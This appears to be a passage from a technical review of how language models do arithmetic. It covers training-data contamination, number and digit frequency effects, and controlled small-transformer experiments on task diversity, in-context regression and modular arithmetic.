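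### Searching for the exact sums

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised sums, its developers searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their arithmetic tests, using two forms of each, such as "347 + 256 =" and "347 plus 256". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved about 1,600 of the additions, so the 17 matches could explain only about 1% of its correct answers. Its mistakes also included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling memorised answers.

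The search would have missed sums written in other ways, such as in columns or table cells. It also provides little evidence about shorter numbers. Numbers below 1,000 form a million ordered pairs, but numbers below 100 form only 10,000, so a large body of text is far more likely to contain any given sum of two-digit numbers than one of three-digit numbers.

Dalton searched for exact matches to sums in 2.6 million public records from the later stages of Olmo-3 7B's training, which include instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Of 98 different sums at each length, the search found 76 with two digits, only one with four digits (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none with six. It did not cover the original training text, where more of the sums may occur.

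Even the original training text of such a model could contain only a fraction of the longer sums. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo-2 models, about 4.6 trillion tokens. Writing out the sum of every ordered pair of six-digit numbers once, some 810 billion sums, would take about 16 trillion tokens at one token per digit. Olmo-3 7B nevertheless got 72.8% of its completed six-digit answers right, so it must have calculated most of them in some way.

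These results are compatible with a strong effect of frequency, because a count of how often 23 occurs includes prices, dates and page references as well as sums. Training on many occurrences of 23 could give a model a more precise internal representation of it, which would help with every sum that includes 23, whether or not that sum appears in the training text. A common number also appears in more of the simple facts, such as 23 × 2 = 46, from which a model might build partial rules. And if common numbers are simply easier to calculate with, accuracy will rise with frequency even in a model that has memorised nothing.

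Finding an exact match in the training data does not prove that a model memorised the text. When an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition, *OLMoTrace* found one step of the solution, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the later training data. The model may have recalled this or worked it out. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating such matches as causes of a model's output.

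### Which documents influence an answer

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to approximate how the probability of a response would change if an individual document had carried slightly more weight in training. A document scores highly if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the response more probable.

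The researchers ranked 5 million documents from the training data of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The smaller model answered 20 arithmetic questions such as (7 − 4) × 7, showing its working. Other questions covered slopes, linear equations and general facts.

In the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions. They contained the answer for only two of the mathematical questions, and for none of them in the larger model. Missing answers don't fully explain this result, because a search of the sample found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had little influence.

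Many of the influential documents showed similar calculations with other numbers. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced the response to one question tended to influence responses to others of the same type. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedures in their training text rather than retrieving answers.

This is good evidence that a model does not look up (7 − 4) × 7. It is weaker evidence against an effect of number frequency, because any influence of the number 7 would be spread thinly across millions of documents, and a ranking of single documents could easily miss it. The method also covered only 2.5 billion tokens, did not account for the effect of instruction tuning, and used tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

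In *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data* (2023), Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues changed the training instead of estimating its effects. They further trained Pythia-2.8B, a base model trained on the Pile, on selected parts of the Pile. They then tested it with eight demonstrations on 200 problems of each type, after removing any test problems they found in the selected text.

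| Pythia-2.8B, accuracy (%) after further training on | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Random text | 62.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Mathematical questions with answers | 89.0 | 44.5 | 4.0 |
| Passages with numbers and words such as "thus" | 54.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Code with comments | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The mathematical questions and answers raised accuracy on three-digit addition tenfold compared with random text. Passages chosen because they contained numbers did not help. Many came from sources such as medical papers and legal proceedings, where numbers appear without being added or multiplied. Accuracy on addition apparently depended on how often the model saw solved problems (task coverage) rather than how often it saw numbers.

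The experiment did not vary the frequency of particular numbers, so it cannot show whether 24 would still have an advantage over 23. The improvement was also narrow. After training on questions and answers alone, the model's accuracy on word problems with written working fell to zero, compared with 12.8% after training on random text.

Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the components of OLMo-2 7B's weights that it used most when reciting memorised passages. The model became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected. Arithmetic may therefore use some of the same components as recitation. The researchers suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised components with few other uses, but they do not infer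 that the model had memorised individual sums. Their description would also fit the partial rules for number ranges that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

Frequency is more clearly linked to how models represent facts internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. GPT-J consistently formed a simple internal mapping from one term to the other once the paired terms had occurred together about 2,000 times on average. For OLMo-7B, the threshold was about 1,000.

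Arithmetic may well work differently from factual recall. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that the outputs of Pythia models followed the statistics of their training text more closely on simple knowledge questions than on tasks that needed more reasoning. If sums did work like facts, the important count would be how often the two numbers occur with their answer. The individual numbers in the GPT-J test each occur millions of times, which would be far above such a threshold.

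### Frequency effects in newer models

Newer models make too few errors on short sums for number frequency to have much effect. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that on simple additions the base models Llama 3 8B and 70B scored 100%, OLMo 2 7B 99.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.5%. Even if all of OLMo's errors fell on the least frequent tenth of the numbers, its gap would be only ten points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-J.

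How often a long number occurs in the training text is unlikely to limit how well the strongest models calculate with it. A random 20-digit number will almost never occur there, yet the three best models in Mohsenvand's October 2026 test multiplied such numbers without a mistake when they could reason at length. They could have done this by working with single digits or short groups of digits, all of which are common.

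The frequency of digits still seems to affect what a model writes when it is unsure. In many kinds of real-world data, small leading digits are more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d),

which gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in the text used to train OLMo-2. They then tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on seven kinds of numerical problem, chosen so that every digit was equally common in the correct answers.

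The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits. Each digit made up 10% of the digits in the correct answers, so the problems alone cannot explain the bias. The bias was stronger in the first wrong digit of the model's incorrect answers. Switching off a small set of neurons that favoured particular digits reduced the bias and corrected some of the errors, so the bias probably caused some of them. Unlike the GPT-J study, which concerned the numbers in the question, this experiment concerns the digits a model writes.

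Training for reasoning weakens such effects but may not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, mostly on puzzles with words and letters. It decoded a simple cipher with 92% accuracy when the correct answer was a very probable piece of text, and with 47% accuracy when the answer was very improbable.

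They also compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Earlier models had done much worse on the rare versions, but o1 did about equally well on both in the original tests. When the lists were harder to sort, o1 was less accurate on the rare version.

A model can also need more tokens for the rare version of a task even when its accuracy is nearly the same. o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words, the usual way, and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it needed far more tokens for the second letters. On the task closest to arithmetic, applying a linear function to a number, the common and rare versions differed little in accuracy or tokens.

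## Experiments that control which tasks the training data contains

Common and rare numbers also differ in size and difficulty, so a link between number frequency and accuracy in a large model has many possible explanations. Claims about tasks have a similar problem. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) notes that it is unclear how the tasks GPT-3 can perform from demonstrations relate to its training data.

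Training a small transformer from scratch on generated data avoids this problem. The experimenter knows which tasks the data covers, can remove some of them and train again, and can often calculate the best possible answer to compare with the model's. In the 2022 study, transformers trained this way predicted the values of new linear functions from demonstrations about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. But every training sequence used a new function, so the study does not show how many tasks a model needs to see.

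### Linear regression with a limited list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks in the training data. Each task is a list w of eight hidden weights. A demonstration consists of eight random numbers, x, and an answer, y, which is the weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The model sees several demonstrations that share the same weights and predicts y for the next x. The researchers drew M lists of weights from a normal distribution, trained the model only on those, and tested it on new lists from the same distribution.

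They compared the model with two estimators. One knows only the training tasks, w_1 to w_M, and averages them according to how well they fit the demonstrations:

ŵ = p_1 w_1 + ... + p_M w_M, where p_i = exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / [exp(−E_1 / 2σ²) + ... + exp(−E_M / 2σ²)].

E_i is the sum of task i's squared errors on the demonstrations, and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. No estimator does better on the training tasks than this one. It is the Bayesian average of Xie and colleagues, with equal priors for the training tasks and a prior of zero for all other tasks.

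The other estimator, ridge regression, is the best one when the weights can be anything the normal distribution produces:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here each row of X is one demonstration's input, y contains the answers, and I is the identity matrix. If a task has only one weight, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

For example, suppose each task has the form y = wx, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = −1, and the demonstrations "x = 1, y = 2" and "x = 2, y = 4" come from a new task, w = 2. The squared errors total 5 for w = 1 and 45 for w = −1, so the first estimator puts nearly all its weight on w = 1 and predicts 3 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6. More demonstrations from the new task bring the ridge estimate of w closer to 2, but the first estimator's stays at 1.

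With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first estimator, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To locate the switch, Raventós and colleagues trained the model on more sequences from each task. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this made the model more like the first estimator. Above the threshold, the model became more like ridge regression, even though the first estimator would have had a lower training error.

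The model had plenty of opportunity to memorise the training tasks, since it saw each one in about 3,900 different sequences in the standard run with 32,768 tasks. Approximate memory of those tasks does not explain the result either. The researchers replaced each training task in the first estimator with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still beat this modified estimator.

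The threshold depends on the model, its training, and the tasks. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. When the number of weights per task rose from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. This is slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to fill the space of possible weights, which is exponential.

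Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead applies Bayesian inference to the choice between two methods, memorising the training tasks and learning the distribution behind them. It treats the model as a weighted average of two predictors, one for each method, with weights that depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. Adding training tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex, which favours the general one. Training for longer gives more weight to fit, which favours the memorising predictor because it fits the training data better.

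This account reproduces the switch to the general method as tasks are added, and explains why some models learn to solve new tasks and then lose that ability with further training. With three fitted parameters, it predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly in three settings (linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn). It also predicts that the time before a model loses the ability grows faster than the number of tasks. Perhaps Raventós and colleagues saw no such loss above their threshold because they stopped training before it would have occurred.

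### The variety of tasks

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead kept a region of tasks out of training. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length one, which is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They took the training tasks only from a cap around one pole. A cap that extends 90 degrees from the pole covers half the sphere, and one that extends 180 degrees covers all of it.

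Models trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well only on tasks inside the cap, while those trained on larger caps did equally well on all tasks, even those near the opposite pole. With noisy answers, this change happened at about 135 degrees. The best Bayesian estimator for the training tasks cannot do equally well on all tasks, because its estimates always stay close to the training cap.

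A 120-degree cap covers most of a sphere, 75% in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The result is still impressive because the tasks near the opposite pole were at least 55 degrees from every training task. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees when the researchers changed the number of dimensions, so the share of tasks covered cannot determine it.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the size of the cap. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could solve new tasks only within that cap. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap could solve tasks anywhere on the sphere.

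All of these tasks were still linear functions. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers, even after varied training, largely failed when the relation between inputs and answers was of a type not seen in training. They also cite failures on linear tasks orthogonal to all the training tasks. By analogy, practice with many variants of addition might not prepare a model for another kind of operation.

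### Modular arithmetic with hidden coefficients

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, ran a similar experiment with whole numbers. Every task has the form

z = ax + by mod p,

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The model sees x, y and z in each demonstration, but a and b stay hidden. In *In-Context Algebra* the symbols themselves changed meaning between sequences, whereas here only the operation changes.

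With p = 7, the demonstrations (1, 2) → 0 and (2, 1) → 1 mean that a + 2b and 2a + b leave remainders of 0 and 1, respectively, when divided by 7. Of the 49 possible pairs (a, b), seven fit the first demonstration and only a = 3, b = 2 fits both. For the new input (4, 5), 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1.

A model can also find this answer without working out a and b. The input (4, 5) equals 2 × (1, 2) + (2, 1), so combining the two answers in the same way gives 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. He and colleagues call this method modular regression. A simpler method, ratio matching, works only if the new input is a multiple of a single demonstration. It can answer (4, 2), which is twice (2, 1), but not (4, 5).

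The main experiments used p = 29, which gives 841 tasks. The researchers varied how many of these tasks the training data contained and what share of the input pairs (x, y) it used. They found four regimes in a six-layer transformer:

| Regime | Training tasks, familiar inputs | Training tasks, new inputs | New tasks, familiar inputs | New tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises inputs for known tasks | yes | no | no | no |
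| Generalises within known tasks | yes | yes | no | no |
| Solves new tasks on familiar inputs only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Solves new tasks on any inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When the training data contained at least 256 tasks, about 30% of all possible tasks, the model began to use examples in the prompt to solve tasks it had not been trained on. At the same time, its performance on the training tasks got worse. He et al. infer that the model had stopped choosing from a memorised list and was working out the task from the prompt. With exactly 256 tasks, the six-layer model later lost this ability as training continued, as one would expect from the account by Wurgaft et al.

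With one demonstration, both the two-layer and four-layer models used ratio matching. With about ten, the four-layer model had switched to modular regression and was nearly perfect on new tasks, while the two-layer model still relied on ratio matching. For p = 29, the non-zero inputs fall into 30 groups of multiples, so ratio matching can solve at most about a third of these inputs with ten demonstrations.

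Two demonstrations usually contain enough information to identify a and b. The two-layer model could not make full use of even ten, although it had been trained on hundreds of similar tasks. Enough examples in the prompt do not help a model that cannot combine them.

### Missing numbers, digits and lengths

A controlled experiment can also test how the choice of numbers in the training data affects a model. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. They first compared ways of writing the training examples.

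| Format of the training examples | Tokens per example | Examples needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 128+367=495 | 13 | not reached (about 87% with 10,000) |
| Answer reversed: 128+367=594 | 15 | about 4,000 |
| Digit sums and carries written out | 64 | about 2,000 |
| Detailed written working | 281 | about 1,000 |

When answers are written in reverse, the model doesn't have to work out carries in advance. Training on detailed working required even fewer examples but more text, about 281,000 tokens compared with roughly 60,000 for reversed answers.

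The researchers then excluded 500 randomly chosen numbers from the training data. The model trained on reversed answers still scored 100% on sums that included them, and accuracy with the ordinary format did not drop significantly either. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the frequency effect in GPT-J. However, their model reads one character at a time, so it had seen every digit of the missing numbers in other numbers. A model that reads 23 as a single token cannot rely on having seen 2 and 3 elsewhere.

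Missing digits did more harm. A model trained on reversed answers without any 5 in the ones place scored 66% on sums with a 5 there. The corresponding scores were 94.2% for the tens place and 85.5% for the hundreds. Missing lengths did the most harm. After training on numbers with one or three digits, the model could not add two-digit numbers at all.

*Nothing from Something* removes zero from nearly every position in its training data. The training set consists of 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appears only as the last digit of two-digit answers, as in 5 + 5 = 10. The test problems have zero as one of the numbers added or subtracted, or as the answer.

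None of the models learned to solve these problems, whether or not they had first been trained on language. Two open models with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed when the researchers gave them new tokens for the digits and signs, so that they could not use what they had already learned about "0".

Adding a modest number of problems with zero to the training data changed this. With 64 of them, the model that had first learned language scored over 60%, and with 1,024 it scored over 90%. A model without language training needed about twice as many to match it. Language training seems to help a model learn about zero, but the experiment does not show how. The filter had rewritten most numbers as words instead of deleting them, so the language training may well have included the word "zero" in ordinary sentences.

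The paper calls these added problems few-shot examples, but they were training data that changed the model's parameters, not demonstrations in a prompt. The models were also trained on one problem at a time, so their training did not reward learning from earlier examples. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a demonstration such as "4 + 0 = 4" would have been enough for a model trained to learn from earlier examples.

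When the researchers left out other digits in turn, the models performed best on missing digits in the middle of the range and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, the hardest were 0 and 7. The models may be able to place a missing 5 between 4 and 6, but 0 and 9 each have only one neighbour.

### A small model that does worse on a bare question

Lee and colleagues also reproduced the puzzle of the bare question in a model whose training data they knew completely. They trained it on problems from five operations, mixed in random order, and then tested it on a question alone and on the same question after demonstrations or ordinary text.

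| Accuracy (%) | Question alone | Demonstrations of the same operation | Demonstrations of another operation | Ordinary text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.0 | 96.5 | 96.9 to 97.1 | 88.7 |
| Subtraction | 72.8 | 79.6 | 81.3 to 81.8 | 68.9 |
| Multiplication | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.9 to 19.6 | 15.5 |
| Sine | 34.7 | 32.6 | 33.4 to 34.4 | 34.0 |
| Square root | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 to 26.7 | 26.0 |

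For addition, subtraction and multiplication, examples of a different operation helped at least as much as examples of the right one. Square root examples cannot have taught the model to add, and the plus sign already identified the operation. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the random order of the training problems, in which any operation could follow any other. A question with nothing before it was probably less familiar to this model than one that followed other problems.

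Other tests support this explanation. In a model trained only on addition, demonstrations with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones, while ordinary text before the question lowered accuracy. Such text did little harm to a model trained on Shakespeare's plays with enough additions scattered through them. One demonstration produced most of the gain, and adding more brought no significant improvement.

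These results show that demonstrations can raise accuracy just by making the prompt resemble the training data, but not that this fully explains their effect in large models. Demonstrations raised addition accuracy by less than ten points here, compared with more than 80 in GPT-J, whose training data contained far more kinds of text that could follow a question.

### Formal definitions of coverage

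Recent theory defines coverage in several ways. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how much less probable a trained model makes good responses than the data distribution does. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. A low value is good, because it means that the model rarely makes a response N or more times too improbable.

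Suppose that, for some prompt, the data distribution gives the answer 124 a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.02, a ratio of 45. This response counts against the model for N = 10 but not for N = 100. That makes sense if N is the number of attempts, because a model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a program can pick the best of N responses.

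The theory does not predict when demonstrations are enough. It assumes that the training data already covers the task and is about whether the model has kept that coverage. Demonstrations change the prompt x, so they could make the right answer much more probable, but the definition gives no way to calculate by how much.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as a property of the training data alone. Data containing (3 + 5) × 2 = 16 and (2 + 6) × 2 = 16 gives some evidence that 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 are interchangeable. Two such fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts and always give the same result. The k-coverage of a dataset contains every input that can be reached from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. If the data also contains (3 + 5)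 × 7, then (2 + 6) × 7 is in its coverage for k = 1.

To test the definition, Chang and colleagues trained transformers on two-step tasks made from random tables, which have no shortcuts such as a + b = b + a. Accuracy on a new input rose with the number of shared contexts that supported it. Outside the coverage, accuracy was no better than guessing. In theory, a table with n symbols requires about n^c examples, with c between 2 and 2.5, and the measured value of c was 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore takes almost five times as much data. Models with 20 times as many parameters needed the same amount of data.

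Chang and colleagues' account may explain why rare numbers are harder, since a rare combination has fewer shared contexts to support it. But coverage in this sense does not limit everything a model can do. In *Nothing from Something*, a digit that never appears among the numbers to be added has no shared contexts there, but the models did better with a missing 5 than with a missing 0. Chang and colleagues accept that models can go beyond coverage by using general properties of an operation or by reusing the same step in different places. Their definition predicts which inputs a model will solve after training and does not address demonstrations in the prompt.

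Three other theories come closer to predicting when demonstrations are enough. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume that the training data is a mixture of hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model needs only a limited number of demonstrations to perform a task in that mixture. They also find that the demonstrations identify the task more than they teach it.

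Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, study the case where test tasks are distributed differently from training tasks. They derive an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer that does linear regression. From this formula they obtain a measure of how useful the training tasks are for the test tasks, and the measure also predicted the performance of more realistic transformers. They found that adding variety to the training tasks can help or harm, depending on how well the training and test tasks match.

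*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead describes the variety of training tasks by the low-dimensional subspaces they come from. It proves that enough variety lets a model solve tasks that had zero probability in training, and finds the same effect in GPT-2-style transformers. Nobody has a description of the tasks in a web-trained model's training text as a distribution, so none of the three theories can be applied to "48 # 76" in such a model.

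### From small models to models trained on web text

The numbers from these experiments may not apply to large language models, because the thresholds depend on the size of the model, the noise and the details of training. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and measure their diversity.

The modular arithmetic experiment also used unusually orderly training, with every batch containing all the training tasks equally often. When He and colleagues drew the batches at random, the model could not learn any of the tasks. Web text has no such balance, and very little of it consists of lists of demonstrations. Models trained only on such lists never have to choose between answering a question and continuing it in some other way. They can therefore show how a model infers and carries out a task, but they are little help in explaining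 the failures to answer that probably caused GPT-J's near-zero scores.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, reversing the digits of the answers helped a small model with both addition and subtraction. But when Lee and colleagues trained the largest version of GPT-3 further on 1,000 examples, reversal raised its addition score from 34.0% to 80.9% and lowered its subtraction score from 84.8% to 66.0%. They suspect that GPT-3 first had to unlearn the usual order.

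A few small models solved regression tasks and pairs (a, b) that were not in their training data. This is enough to show that a transformer can learn a task from demonstrations without having trained on that task. The experiments provide little evidence about how often large models do the same.

Some effects carry over to more realistic settings. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies whether models can perform new combinations of known tasks. Performance improved significantly when the training examples included composition equivalences, which are related to the interchangeable fragments of Chang and colleagues. The same change helped language models predict the output of programs in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

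*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tests a much larger gap between training and use. Its model trains only on sequences from artificial processes, so it has to learn natural language entirely from the prompt. Synthetic training can evidently teach a model to learn from context, even when that context is real language. Exact arithmetic, unlike text prediction, does not tolerate small errors, so a model trained this way might still be unable to add.
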